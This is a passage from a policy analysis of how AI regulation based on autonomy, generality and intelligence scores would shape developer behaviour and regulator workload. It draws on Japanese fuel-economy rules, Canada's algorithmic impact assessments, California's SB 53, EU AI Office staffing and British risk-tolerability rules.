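Even a lasting cut may do little if users can compensate for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on H800s, which have a slower interconnect than H100s. Allen cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's technical improvements are ideal for chips with a slow interconnect. Allen judged the company's models of January 2025 comparable to the best American ones of the previous summer. The slower interconnect made DeepSeek's work harder but did not keep it far from the frontier. Some reports say that DeepSeek also had H100s, which weakens this evidence, but it suggests that skilled engineers can compensate for much of one weak specification.

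Developers choose the cheapest way to comply, which may not be the safest. A passive tool of the kind Aguirre prefers, scoring 0.30 for autonomy and 0.95 for both generality and intelligence, would earn 220, a loss of 23%, and the product of its three scores would be 0.27. A developer that can comply by losing only 6% has little reason to build such a tool, particularly if its competitors do not.

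A legislature might try to force a larger change by lowering the autonomy threshold to 0.4. This would ban the held-back agent but still permit the passive expert adviser. However, a developer whose system scores 0.95 on everything could avoid the ban by cutting generality or intelligence to 0.79 instead, again a reduction of 0.16. To prevent this, the legislature would have to lower all three thresholds. At 0.4 each, the ban would cover the near-miss, just-over and held-back agents, and its share of the cube would rise from 0.8% to 21.6%.

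## How developers respond to a graded score

A smooth graded score has no threshold for developers to stay just below. But every property that raises the score also adds to a developer's regulatory burden, so developers still have a reason to design their products around the law, and which products they build depends on the scoring formula.

### What a smooth charge rewards

Suppose again that a developer earns 100 for each unit of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Instead of a ban, the law imposes a charge equal to 150 times the product of the three scores. The charge could be a fee or the cost of testing and insurance. An additive charge of 50 per unit of each property would be the same for a system that scores 1 on all three, but it would lead developers to make different choices.

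| Autonomy, generality, intelligence | Income | Product charge | Net income | Additive charge | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.79, 1, 1 | 279 | 118.5 | 160.5 | 139.5 | 139.5 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Under the product charge, the developer gains about 10 by reducing autonomy to 0.79, which would be enough to satisfy a ban. It gains more by reducing autonomy further, and most by giving it up entirely, because when generality and intelligence are both 1, a full unit of autonomy earns 100 but adds 150 to the charge. Giving up generality or intelligence instead would be equally profitable. Unlike a ban with thresholds of 0.8, which rewards only a small cut, a multiplicative charge can therefore reward real specialisation.

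Under the additive charge, each unit earns the developer 100 and costs 50 regardless of the rest of the system, so the developer keeps all three properties. A rate above 100 per unit would make every system unprofitable, including the harmless ones, so no rate gives the developer a reason to drop just one property.

Under Aguirre's tiers, a developer gains by turning the passive expert adviser into an agent that scores 0.79 on each property. The product charge also removes that gain, because under it the adviser nets about 177 as it is and would net 163 as an agent.

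These results depend on the rate and on what customers pay for. At 90 times the product, a system with all three properties nets 210, so the developer has no reason to specialise. Although the charge rises smoothly, the developer's best choice switches abruptly once the rate passes 100. If customers pay only for the combination, so that income is 300 times the product, a charge of 150 times the product takes half the income and the developer keeps all three properties.

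### Offsetting a dangerous property

Developers can also lower a score through compensation, by reducing one property while raising another. For example, an agent that manages a power grid might score 0.60 for autonomy, 0.50 for generality and 0.90 for intelligence. Its developer removes the ability to translate and write essays, which no customer used, and generality falls to 0.20. The developer then raises autonomy to 0.90, so the agent can cut off a district without asking anyone. The mean stays at 0.67, and the product falls from 0.27 to 0.16. Removing those abilities may make the agent less likely to escape control, but it does not protect the grid.

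The more features a score includes, the more easily a developer can find a harmless one to give up. Under OWASP's equal weights, a developer could replace an agent's chat box with a form, raise the agent from partial to full autonomy, and still end up with a lower total.

Canada's government already uses a score with many features. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate decisions about people. The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, including 52 for the system's impact and 55 for the data it uses. A system with every point for impact and none for anything else would score 31%, which counts as "moderate impact". Such a system is unlikely, since one with severe effects would probably earn points elsewhere, but the example shows how much low scores in other areas can dilute a high score in the area that matters most.

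### Heavier cars in Japan

Carmakers have changed their products in response to a formula of this kind. Japan requires new cars to meet a fuel economy target, which is lower for heavier cars. Economists call this attribute-based regulation, in which the strictness of a rule about one characteristic (here fuel economy) depends on another (here weight).

Japan's fuel-economy targets for cars fall in steps as weight rises. From 2001 to 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for one at 1,520. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, sorted every version of every new car sold in Japan into 10-kilogram bands and estimated from the rest of the distribution how many versions would have been at each step without the rule. At 1,520 kilograms, there were 3.75 times as many as expected. When the government moved the steps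 in 2009, the clusters of cars moved to the new steps.

Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars use more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the rule, and they are more dangerous to other people on the road. By a rough calculation, the added deaths cost $1 billion a year.

These clusters are partly a response to notches, since the targets fall in steps. But in Ito and Sallee's theory, a smooth schedule also distorts weight, and a steeper slope distorts it more. A second comparison supports the theory. In 2009 the government introduced a subsidy of about $1,000 for buyers of any model that met the new target for its weight. Among the 675 models Ito and Sallee followed from 2008 to 2012, most ordinary cars that came to qualify had gained both fuel economy and weight. Kei-cars are very small cars whose targets hardly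 vary with weight, and most of those that came to qualify had gained fuel economy and lost a little weight. The comparison isn't conclusive, because kei-car buyers may care more about fuel.

Basing the target on weight also had a benefit, because a single target for all cars would have cost the makers of heavy ones much more. Ito and Sallee found in simulations that the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single target when companies could not trade credits. They conclude that the target should vary less with an attribute when manufacturers can easily change that attribute.

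For AI, the lesson depends on what the score measures. A developer who makes a system less autonomous to reduce a charge has done what the legislature intended. But if the score counts a feature that only tends to accompany danger, a developer can remove that feature and reduce the charge without necessarily making the system less dangerous, much like a carmaker adding weight to a car.

### Disputes over weights

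Companies also try to change the formula. For 2015, the European Union allowed cars to emit an extra 4.57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for every additional 100 kilograms of weight. *German manufacturers calling for weaker car fuel efficiency targets* (Transport & Environment, 2012) reports that the European Commission was expected to settle on 3.33 grams for 2020, but BMW, Daimler and VW lobbied to keep the higher figure. For a car 300 kilograms above the reference weight, the difference is almost 4 grams per kilometre. Transport & Environment was a party to the dispute, since it campaigns for stricter limits. But Ito and Sallee also mention a view that the European rule was designed to favour German carmakers, and the American one to favour Detroit.

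AI companies would have similar reasons to argue over the weights. Suppose the charge is 150 times the weighted mean of the three properties. If the legislature gives autonomy half the total weight instead of a third, the driverless car's charge rises from 90 to 101 and the passive expert adviser's falls from 108 to 92. Companies can also lobby over the thresholds of a ban, but a formula gives them more numbers to dispute, and voters will find it harder to see who gains from each one.

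Even a regulator free of lobbying might not choose weights that reflect danger alone. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models people who can distort the features that go into a score. For example, a borrower can improve their credit score by spreading spending across several credit cards, without becoming less likely to default. In Ball's model, the most accurate formula gives some features less weight than undistorted data would justify, to discourage distortion, and gives others more weight so that the score is right on average.

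The correction is larger when developers differ more in how easily they can distort a feature. If they all inflated it by the same amount, whoever used the score could subtract that amount. But when some developers can disguise autonomy much more easily than others, the most accurate score may put less weight on autonomy, however dangerous autonomy is. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, similarly find that the best rule puts less weight on data that people can manipulate. These models apply to disguise, where the underlying quality stays the same, so they are not a reason to lower the weight when developers respond by making their systems safer.

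### Room for judgement in the answers

A developer can lower a score without changing the product or the formula if the answers are a matter of judgement. Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that similar tools from Dubai and Ghana also rely on self-assessment. The Canadian instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so ignorance on a risk question makes a system look safer. This is the reverse of the US military standard's rule for unfinished software checks. As safeguards, Canada requires departments to repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, publish the result, and be ready to supply evidence on request.

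Honest assessors can disagree widely about a score, which gives a developer plenty of room to choose a favourable one. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 users of the CVSS severity rating to score four software flaws each. For the part of the rating called Scope, users had to decide whether a flaw can affect anything beyond the component that contains it. On each of the five flaws analysed for Scope, about 60% of assessors gave one answer and 40% the other, and a statistical measure of their agreement was close to zero.

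Nine months later, 59 of the assessors rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity class of at least one. Depending on the flaw, between about a third and just over half of the repeat ratings were in a different class. Assessors with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate. Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen flaws and questions that experts found troublesome, so disagreement in everyday use is probably lower.

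These assessors had nothing to gain from a low rating, yet one admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to get a low score that seemed right. A developer whose duties depend on the score could do the same wherever two answers are defensible. OWASP's score allows this at two stages, because it starts from a CVSS rating and then adds ten more judgements about the agent.

### Choosing the most favourable test

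Measured scores depend less on opinion, but companies can still choose which measurements to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

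To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so chance could easily explain the gap between the identical copies. A company that publishes only its best score benefits from this kind of luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, but the scores of the identical copies are hard to dispute.

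A developer facing a charge would look for low scores instead of high ones. If measured autonomy has a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of 27 independent results will typically be about 0.2 below the true score. For a system whose true scores are all 1, reporting that result would cut the charge from 150 to 120. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The lowest of three results would still typically be about 0.08 too low. Averaging every valid result, as in US fuel economy tests, would remove the gain from picking the lowest.

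### Notches return with tiers

Manipulating the score becomes more useful to developers when a regulator divides it into tiers. Suppose a law sets the tier boundaries for the product of the three properties at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The near-miss agent (0.47) and the just-over agent (0.53) are again in different tiers. The maker of the passive expert adviser can move it down a tier by lowering its autonomy from 0.30 to 0.29.

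OWASP's bands have the same effect. Its manipulated online assistant scores 7.1, just inside the high band. If the assessor rated one of the ten features half a step lower, the score would be 6.7 and the flaw would drop out of the high band. In Canada's tool, a project with 95 of the 169 risk points is in Level III, the second-highest class. If it earns 62 of the 77 points for protective measures, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score and the project drops to Level II. With 61 points, it gets no deduction and stays in Level III.

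When people who benefit from a tier also supply the answers, scores can cluster on the favourable side of the cutoff, as they did in Colombia. From 1994 the government gave families a poverty score from 0 to 100, based on household interviews run by municipal officials. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) shows that the number of families dropped sharply just above 47, but only after officials learned the formula in about 1997. Household surveys that had no effect on benefits showed no such drop.

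Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month, and found that 97% of those families scored below 47. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people mainly altered the answers rather than the score itself. The drop in the number of families at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found similar clustering among households at a welfare cutoff in Georgia. Publishing a formula helps honest developers plan, but dishonest developers can also use it to work out which answers to change.

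A legislature can set fees and hours of testing without tiers, but a prohibition needs a cutoff. The developer of a system that scores 1 on everything still has 150 left after paying the charge of 150. A regulator could make the charge rise without limit near the top of the scale, but then each developer would go as far as it could afford, and the richest would go furthest. A law that bans a certain kind of system has to define that kind, and developers will design products that fall just within the limit, as Nvidia did with the A800.

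### Smaller rewards for small lies

A smooth charge does make small misreports less profitable than they are under a ban. Suppose the just-over agent is already finished and its developer can't easily redesign it. Reporting its autonomy as 0.79 instead of 0.81 would save the developer 2 in charges. Under a ban, the same false figure would preserve the agent's whole income of 243. If inspectors catch one such lie in ten, a fine of just over 20 makes lying unprofitable under the charge, but under the ban the fine would have to exceed 2,430.

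A developer can still profit from a large lie. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on all three properties and its developer reports autonomy as 0.79. The lie saves the developer about 22 under the charge but only 16 under the ban if redesign is easy, because the developer could have complied honestly by giving up 16 of income. A smooth charge also gives every developer some reason to understate its scores, including developers whose systems are far from any threshold that a ban would use.

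A smooth schedule would also make misreports harder to spot. Ito and Sallee could detect manipulation in Japan because cars clustered at the steps in the schedule, and Camacho and Conover could detect it in Colombia because families clustered at the cutoff score of 47. Without such clusters, a regulator would have to find false scores by retesting systems from across the whole range.

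## How the work of oversight grows

Every check that a law on AI requires takes staff, including retesting. A regulator has to classify systems to find out which ones the law covers and how strictly, and then supervise those it covers. A rule that covers only systems strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence reduces the work of both tasks, but by a smaller proportion as more systems become strong in all three.

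### Testing one property at a time

An inspector enforcing a ban on systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence can stop testing at the first weak property. Suppose each property is strong with probability p, independently of the others. The inspector always runs the first test, runs the second with probability p, and runs the third with probability p², for an average of 1 + p + p² tests per system. A full graded score or a count of strong properties always needs three tests.

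| Chance that a property is strong | Tests per 1,000 systems under the ban | Tests per 1,000 systems for a full score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,110 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,750 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,710 | 3,000 |

The order of the tests matters if the probabilities differ. Suppose 20% of systems are strong in autonomy, 50% in generality and 80% in intelligence. An inspector needs 1.3 tests on average when testing in that order and 2.2 in the reverse order.

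The best order for the tests also depends on how long each one takes. Measuring autonomy may mean watching an agent work for days, while reading a product's description is often enough to tell whether it is narrow. If the autonomy test takes 100 hours and the generality test takes 10, testing generality first takes an average of 60 hours per system, compared with 102 for testing autonomy first, even though more systems fail the autonomy test.

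Aguirre's safe harbours would be cheaper still, since the developer names the weak property and an auditor checks only that one.

Inspectors can take a similar shortcut under a graded law if systems with low scores have no duties. Suppose duties begin when the product of a system's three scores reaches 0.25. The driverless car scores 0.20 for generality, so its product cannot exceed 0.20, and the inspector doesn't need to assess the other two scores. The mean is less helpful, because a system that scores 0.20 for generality could still average 0.73.

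### Supervising the systems that are caught

Suppose again that there are 1,000 systems, and that supervising one takes 1,000 hours a year if it is strong in all three properties, 100 hours if it is strong in two, and 10 hours if it is strong in one. These hourly figures are invented. Graded tiers require supervision of all three groups, while a narrow rule requires it only for systems strong in all three properties.

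| Strong properties | Hours per system | Systems at p = 0.1 | Total hours | Systems at p = 0.5 | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 125 | 125,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 27 | 2,700 | 375 | 37,500 |
| 1 | 10 | 243 | 2,430 | 375 | 3,750 |
| 0 | 0 | 729 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 6,130 | 1,000 | 166,250 |

At p = 0.1 the tiers take about six times as many hours as the narrow rule (6,130 against 1,000), but at p = 0.5 they take only a third more (166,250 against 125,000). The ratio falls because the number of systems strong in all three properties grows with the cube of p. When p rises fivefold, that group grows 125-fold, while the group with two strong properties grows 14-fold and the group with one grows by about half. Systems strong in all three also take the most hours each, so they come to account for most of the total, and both designs have to supervise them.

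If x is the odds that a property is weak, (1 − p)/p, the ratio between the two workloads is

tiers / narrow rule = 1 + 0.3x + 0.03x².

As p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1, and the gap between the narrow rule and the tiers shrinks as a ratio. But the gap in hours grows from 5,130 to 41,250, and hours are what matter to an agency with a fixed staff. The narrow rule's workload is also less predictable, since its hours grow 125-fold between the two cases, compared with 27-fold for the tiers.

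Correlation between the properties brings the two designs' workloads closer together. In the extreme case, where every system is strong in all three properties or in none, p = 0.1 puts 100 systems in the triple intersection instead of one, and both designs take 100,000 hours. If half the systems follow this pattern and half are independent, the tiers take about 53,100 hours and the narrow rule 50,500. So if progress in AI raises the three properties together, the middle tiers add little work, and the workload depends mainly on how many systems are strong in all three. If developers instead avoid combining the properties, so that 300 systems are strong in exactly one, the tiers take 3,000 hours and the narrow rule none.

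Testing can easily take more time than supervision. If each test takes 10 hours, classifying 1,000 systems at p = 0.1 takes 11,100 hours under the narrow rule and 30,000 under the tiers. Both figures are several times the hours then needed for supervision. As long as dangerous systems are rare, most of the work is finding them.

### What a lower class saves in aviation

The tenfold steps in those invented costs favour the graded design. Aguirre's March tiers, for example, would require an approved safety case for systems strong in two properties as well as for those strong in all three, so the real step between them might be much smaller. For comparison, Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, has five levels based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The levels exist partly to keep the cost of assurance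 down. Each has a number of objectives, such as showing that tests cover the requirements, and some objectives need independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
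| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator, applicants should satisfy every objective for their level and produce all the associated records.

Software that drops from level A to level C has to meet an eighth fewer objectives but needs five-sixths fewer independent checks. Estimates of oversight hours for AI therefore depend heavily on which measure is used. Suppose systems with three strong properties had the duties of level A, those with two had level C, and those with one had level D. At p = 0.1, these tiers would take about 114,000 hours if hours were proportional to the number of objectives, and 21,700 if they were proportional to the number of independent checks. The narrow rule would take 1,000.

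The true cost of aviation software probably falls faster than the number of objectives does, because level A also requires more exhaustive testing of the code. Still, a legislature that wants a graded law to require little oversight work has to make the lower duties light, especially in the lowest tier that has any duties, since it holds the most systems. In the version based on the number of objectives, 89,000 of the 114,000 hours go to systems with a single strong property.

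### Canada scores everything first

Canada's rules for automated decisions in government require every project to complete a risk classification. A Government of Canada questionnaire places each project in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the available risk points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then sets duties for each level. A named senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for the assessment and for carrying out the duties.

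Graded scoring can involve long paperwork even when it leads to few requirements. The Government of Canada's 20-page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage the benefit claims workload report a risk score of 30, which puts the system in Level I. At that level, the department needs no peer review, analysis of effects on different groups or public notice. Under a conjunctive cutoff, which covers only systems that meet every criterion, an official could have stopped at the first criterion the system failed.

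Those pages are useful because they let outsiders see why a department thought its system low-risk. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* carries assessments of systems for purposes as different as providing a mental health benefit to veterans and recognizing vaccination certificates at the border. An agency that stops assessing a system at the first weak property leaves a much less detailed record.

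The higher levels need scarcer resources. A guide to peer review from the Government of Canada (2025) recommends involving affected groups, where possible, in reviews at Levels II to IV. Expert reviewers can come from universities, other governments, civil society or private firms, but they must hold a security clearance or be able to get one. The scoring method also has to be maintained. According to the World Privacy Forum, the Canadian team calls its assessment a work in progress and has revised the criteria, requirements and scoring algorithm over the years. A revised formula can move a system to another level even if the system itself has not changed, so each revision may require systems to be classified again.

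### When to exempt small developers

*Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) models a government that spends a fixed amount on each firm it taxes. Auditing a large firm may take longer than auditing a small one, but not in proportion to its size. If the tax from a small firm barely covers the cost of collecting it, the government can do better by exempting every firm below some level of output.

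The exemption creates a notch, and some firms shrink to escape the tax, leaving a "missing middle" of sizes at which no firm produces. Dharmapala and colleagues prove that this waste can be worth accepting. In their model, the cutoff is best when exempting one more firm would raise total production costs by the amount the government would save on administration.

They also prove that a cutoff low enough to exempt only a handful of firms is worse than having no exemption. The firms that shrink to reach it lose about as much profit as they save in tax, and the government loses their payments.

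Suppose supervising any of the six example systems takes at least 100 hours, and the safety gained is worth 1,000 hours times the product of the system's scores. Supervising the protein predictor is worth about 10 hours, so the regulator should exempt it. Supervising the driverless car is worth 126 hours and the passive expert adviser 257, so both are worth supervising. If the minimum were 300 hours, only the three agents would be worth supervising. With a high minimum, a graded law would therefore cover fewer systems and come closer to a narrow one. Anything that reduces the time needed, such as standard tests, widens the range of systems worth covering.

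The model is theoretical and deals with taxes, although the paper describes some of its insights as relevant to regulation. It assumes that firms cannot split up and that the government can observe output at no cost, and neither assumption would hold for AI. The larger problem is that small firms owe little tax more or less by definition, but a small company can build a very dangerous AI model. The theory supports exempting systems that pose little danger, which only sometimes means exempting small companies.

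### California's two tests

California nevertheless uses company size. Its SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for the most advanced models, applies its full duties only to developers that both have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

| | Compute test only | Both tests |
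|---|---|---|
| Report for each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | The same, plus summaries of the assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Public framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes, reviewed every year |
| Reports to the state on risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The same |

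Classifying a developer takes almost no work, since its revenue is in its accounts and it knows how much computation it used. The law is also designed to keep classification easy. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple it is to decide, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A definition based on autonomy, generality and intelligence would do badly on all three criteria, because nobody can measure those properties before the model exists.

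Administrative cost was only part of the reason for the $500 million threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists the increase from $100 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. The same amendments removed independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee calls the bill "very light-touch" because it sets no standard for the documents that developers publish. This is the main reason the state's workload is small, and the workload would be much larger if officials had to decide whether each framework was good enough.

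The revenue test also leaves out some companies that matter. A start-up with rich investors could train a frontier model before it had sold anything. It would have to provide the basic report and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a public framework for managing catastrophic risk. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that California may then need another law.

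### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold covers more systems as the technology advances. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated how quickly that number will grow. It projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs, assumed that other developers would trail the leader as they had since 2010, and counted the models above each threshold.

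| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

Even in the conservative scenario, the number of models counted grows sixfold in three years. The forecast counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that had to examine every released version would have more to examine than the forecast counts.

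The evidence since then is mixed. The median scenario assumed that the yearly number of notable models would grow by 18%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, to 50 in the United States, 30 in China and 5 in South Korea, though counts for a recent year tend to rise later as researchers add models they had missed. The scenario also assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. By mid-2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4's, which was hardly bigger than Grok 3's. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

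Both signs suggest that the median forecast for 2027 may be too high, but undisclosed training runs could easily reverse that conclusion. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and could not confidently rule out another 22. Only nine of the 33 estimates were high-precision, and ten were speculative, mostly because the developers had published too little.

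The number of models above the European threshold is rising. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would keep the workload down. It would also release models from duties that equally capable ones had to meet a few years earlier, which makes sense only if models of that capability have turned out to be less dangerous than legislators feared.

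A ban on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence would face the same pressure, because a fixed score of 0.8 becomes easier to reach as models improve. The rise in p from 0.1 to 0.5 illustrates this in a simplified way.

### The regulator's staff

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The two units that enforce the rules have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts during 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). A panel of 60 outside scientists advises the two units. The office as a whole has more than 140 staff, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament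 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

If each of the 36 evaluators works 1,600 hours a year, the unit has 57,600 hours. With the invented figures for hours per system, that is more than enough for supervision under either design at p = 0.1, but too little under both at p = 0.5. Under the narrow rule, the unit could then supervise 57 of the 125 systems that are strong in all three properties. Under the tiers, the 750 systems with one or two strong properties need 41,250 hours. If officials dealt with those first, perhaps because the law set deadlines for them, they would have time for only 16 of the 125 most dangerous systems. If they started with the most dangerous systems, they would have no time to check whether those in the lower tiers were meeting their duties.

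More money may not solve this quickly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains that Commission staff must be EU citizens, that the Commission faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and that few European specialists are available. In October, critics were still complaining about the pace and resources of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

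A short-staffed regulator can make developers do more of the work of oversight. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office's first formal step was to send model providers written questions on 24 August. Such a request takes officials far less time than an evaluation, but they then depend on the company's answers and still need enough expertise to recognise a bad one.

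### Who pays

Under a ban, the developer of a prohibited system loses the income from it, while other developers pay little or nothing. The public pays the inspectors. The agency cannot easily charge the developers who cause the most concern, because a company that obeys the ban has no prohibited product to charge a fee on, so the agency would have to use taxes or a levy on legal systems. If the law puts the burden of proof on developers, as Aguirre's safe harbours do, companies whose systems are legal pay for the testing instead. The developer of the passive expert adviser, for example, would pay for an audit to show that the adviser is passive.

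Under a graded score, nearly every developer pays to be classified, and those with higher scores also pay to meet their duties. The regulator therefore has many companies it can charge. In the model of Dharmapala and colleagues, if the government taxes every firm, the best fixed fee equals the administrative cost that each firm causes. The fee need not cover costs that firms bear themselves, since firms already take those into account. By this logic, an AI regulator should charge developers for the hours it spends and let them pay directly for their own tests.

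Fixed fees fall hardest on small companies, though. Three tests at $50,000 each would take 15% of the revenue of a developer with $1 million, but only 0.03% for one with $500 million. A graded law can therefore still have a high cost of entry, even if its duties increase gradually.

Laws also differ in which companies they cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have covered auditors and the companies that supply computing power. Covering more kinds of company spreads the work of complying but gives the regulator more companies to supervise.

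### Checking again after release

An AI system that is legal when released can become a prohibited one if its developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it run for longer without approval. Existing laws deal with such changes in different ways. SB 53 counts the computation used for later training toward a model's total, and Canadian departments have to update their assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Under the EU's AI Act, market surveillance authorities check systems already on sale, and can request documents, evaluate the systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission has also had to work out when a modified model counts as a new one. The Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated six expert reports, one of which was on this question.

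Each repeat check takes little work under a conjunctive cutoff, because an inspector only has to confirm that one property is still weak. A graded score, by contrast, may change whenever any property does. Under the cutoff, the inspector should check the weak property that is hardest to strengthen. For the driverless car, that is probably generality. The passive expert adviser's only weak property is autonomy, which is also the easiest to add, so the adviser needs frequent checks.

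The systems to watch most closely are those that lack only one of the three properties. At p = 0.1 there are 27 of them, and checking each one four times a year, at 10 hours per check, would add 1,080 hours to the narrow rule's 1,000 hours of supervision, more than doubling the total. At p = 0.5 there are 375, and their checks would add 15,000 hours to the narrow rule's 125,000.

But an inspector who stops at the first weak property cannot identify all 27 systems that are strong in exactly two. A system that fails a first test for autonomy could be a protein predictor, or it could be an expert adviser that needs only a short program to become an agent. If the inspector always tests the properties in the same order, only the systems that fail the third test are known to be strong in the other two, and on average these are 9 of the 27. To identify all 27, the inspector has to test each system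 until two properties have proved weak or all three tests are done. That takes 2,190 tests per 1,000 systems instead of 1,110, so the regulator loses more than half of the tests it saved by stopping early.

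## Combining a ban with graded duties

A legislature can keep the ban and add graded duties below the threshold, so that systems just under it don't go unregulated. British safety regulators have combined bans with graded duties since the late 1980s.

### The tolerability of risk

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of nuclear risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) divides risks into three groups. Some risks are so great, or their outcomes so bad, that the regulator must refuse them altogether. Others are so small that they need no further precaution. Operators must reduce any risk in between until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE distinguishes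 tolerating a risk, which means keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible, from accepting it more or less as it is.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the framework to all industries. Its limits apply to a person's annual risk of death.

| Region | Workers | Public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
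| Tolerable | From 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combined several kinds of rule because each has a fault when used alone. A fixed limit protects everyone equally, but regulators tend to apply it to worst-case scenarios, which overstates risks and can make safety needlessly expensive. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A duty to use the best technology ignores cost and could require a furniture maker to keep its factory as clean as a drug company's. In HSE's framework, the fixed limit applies in the region of unacceptable risk, costs and benefits matter most below that region, and good practice applies everywhere.

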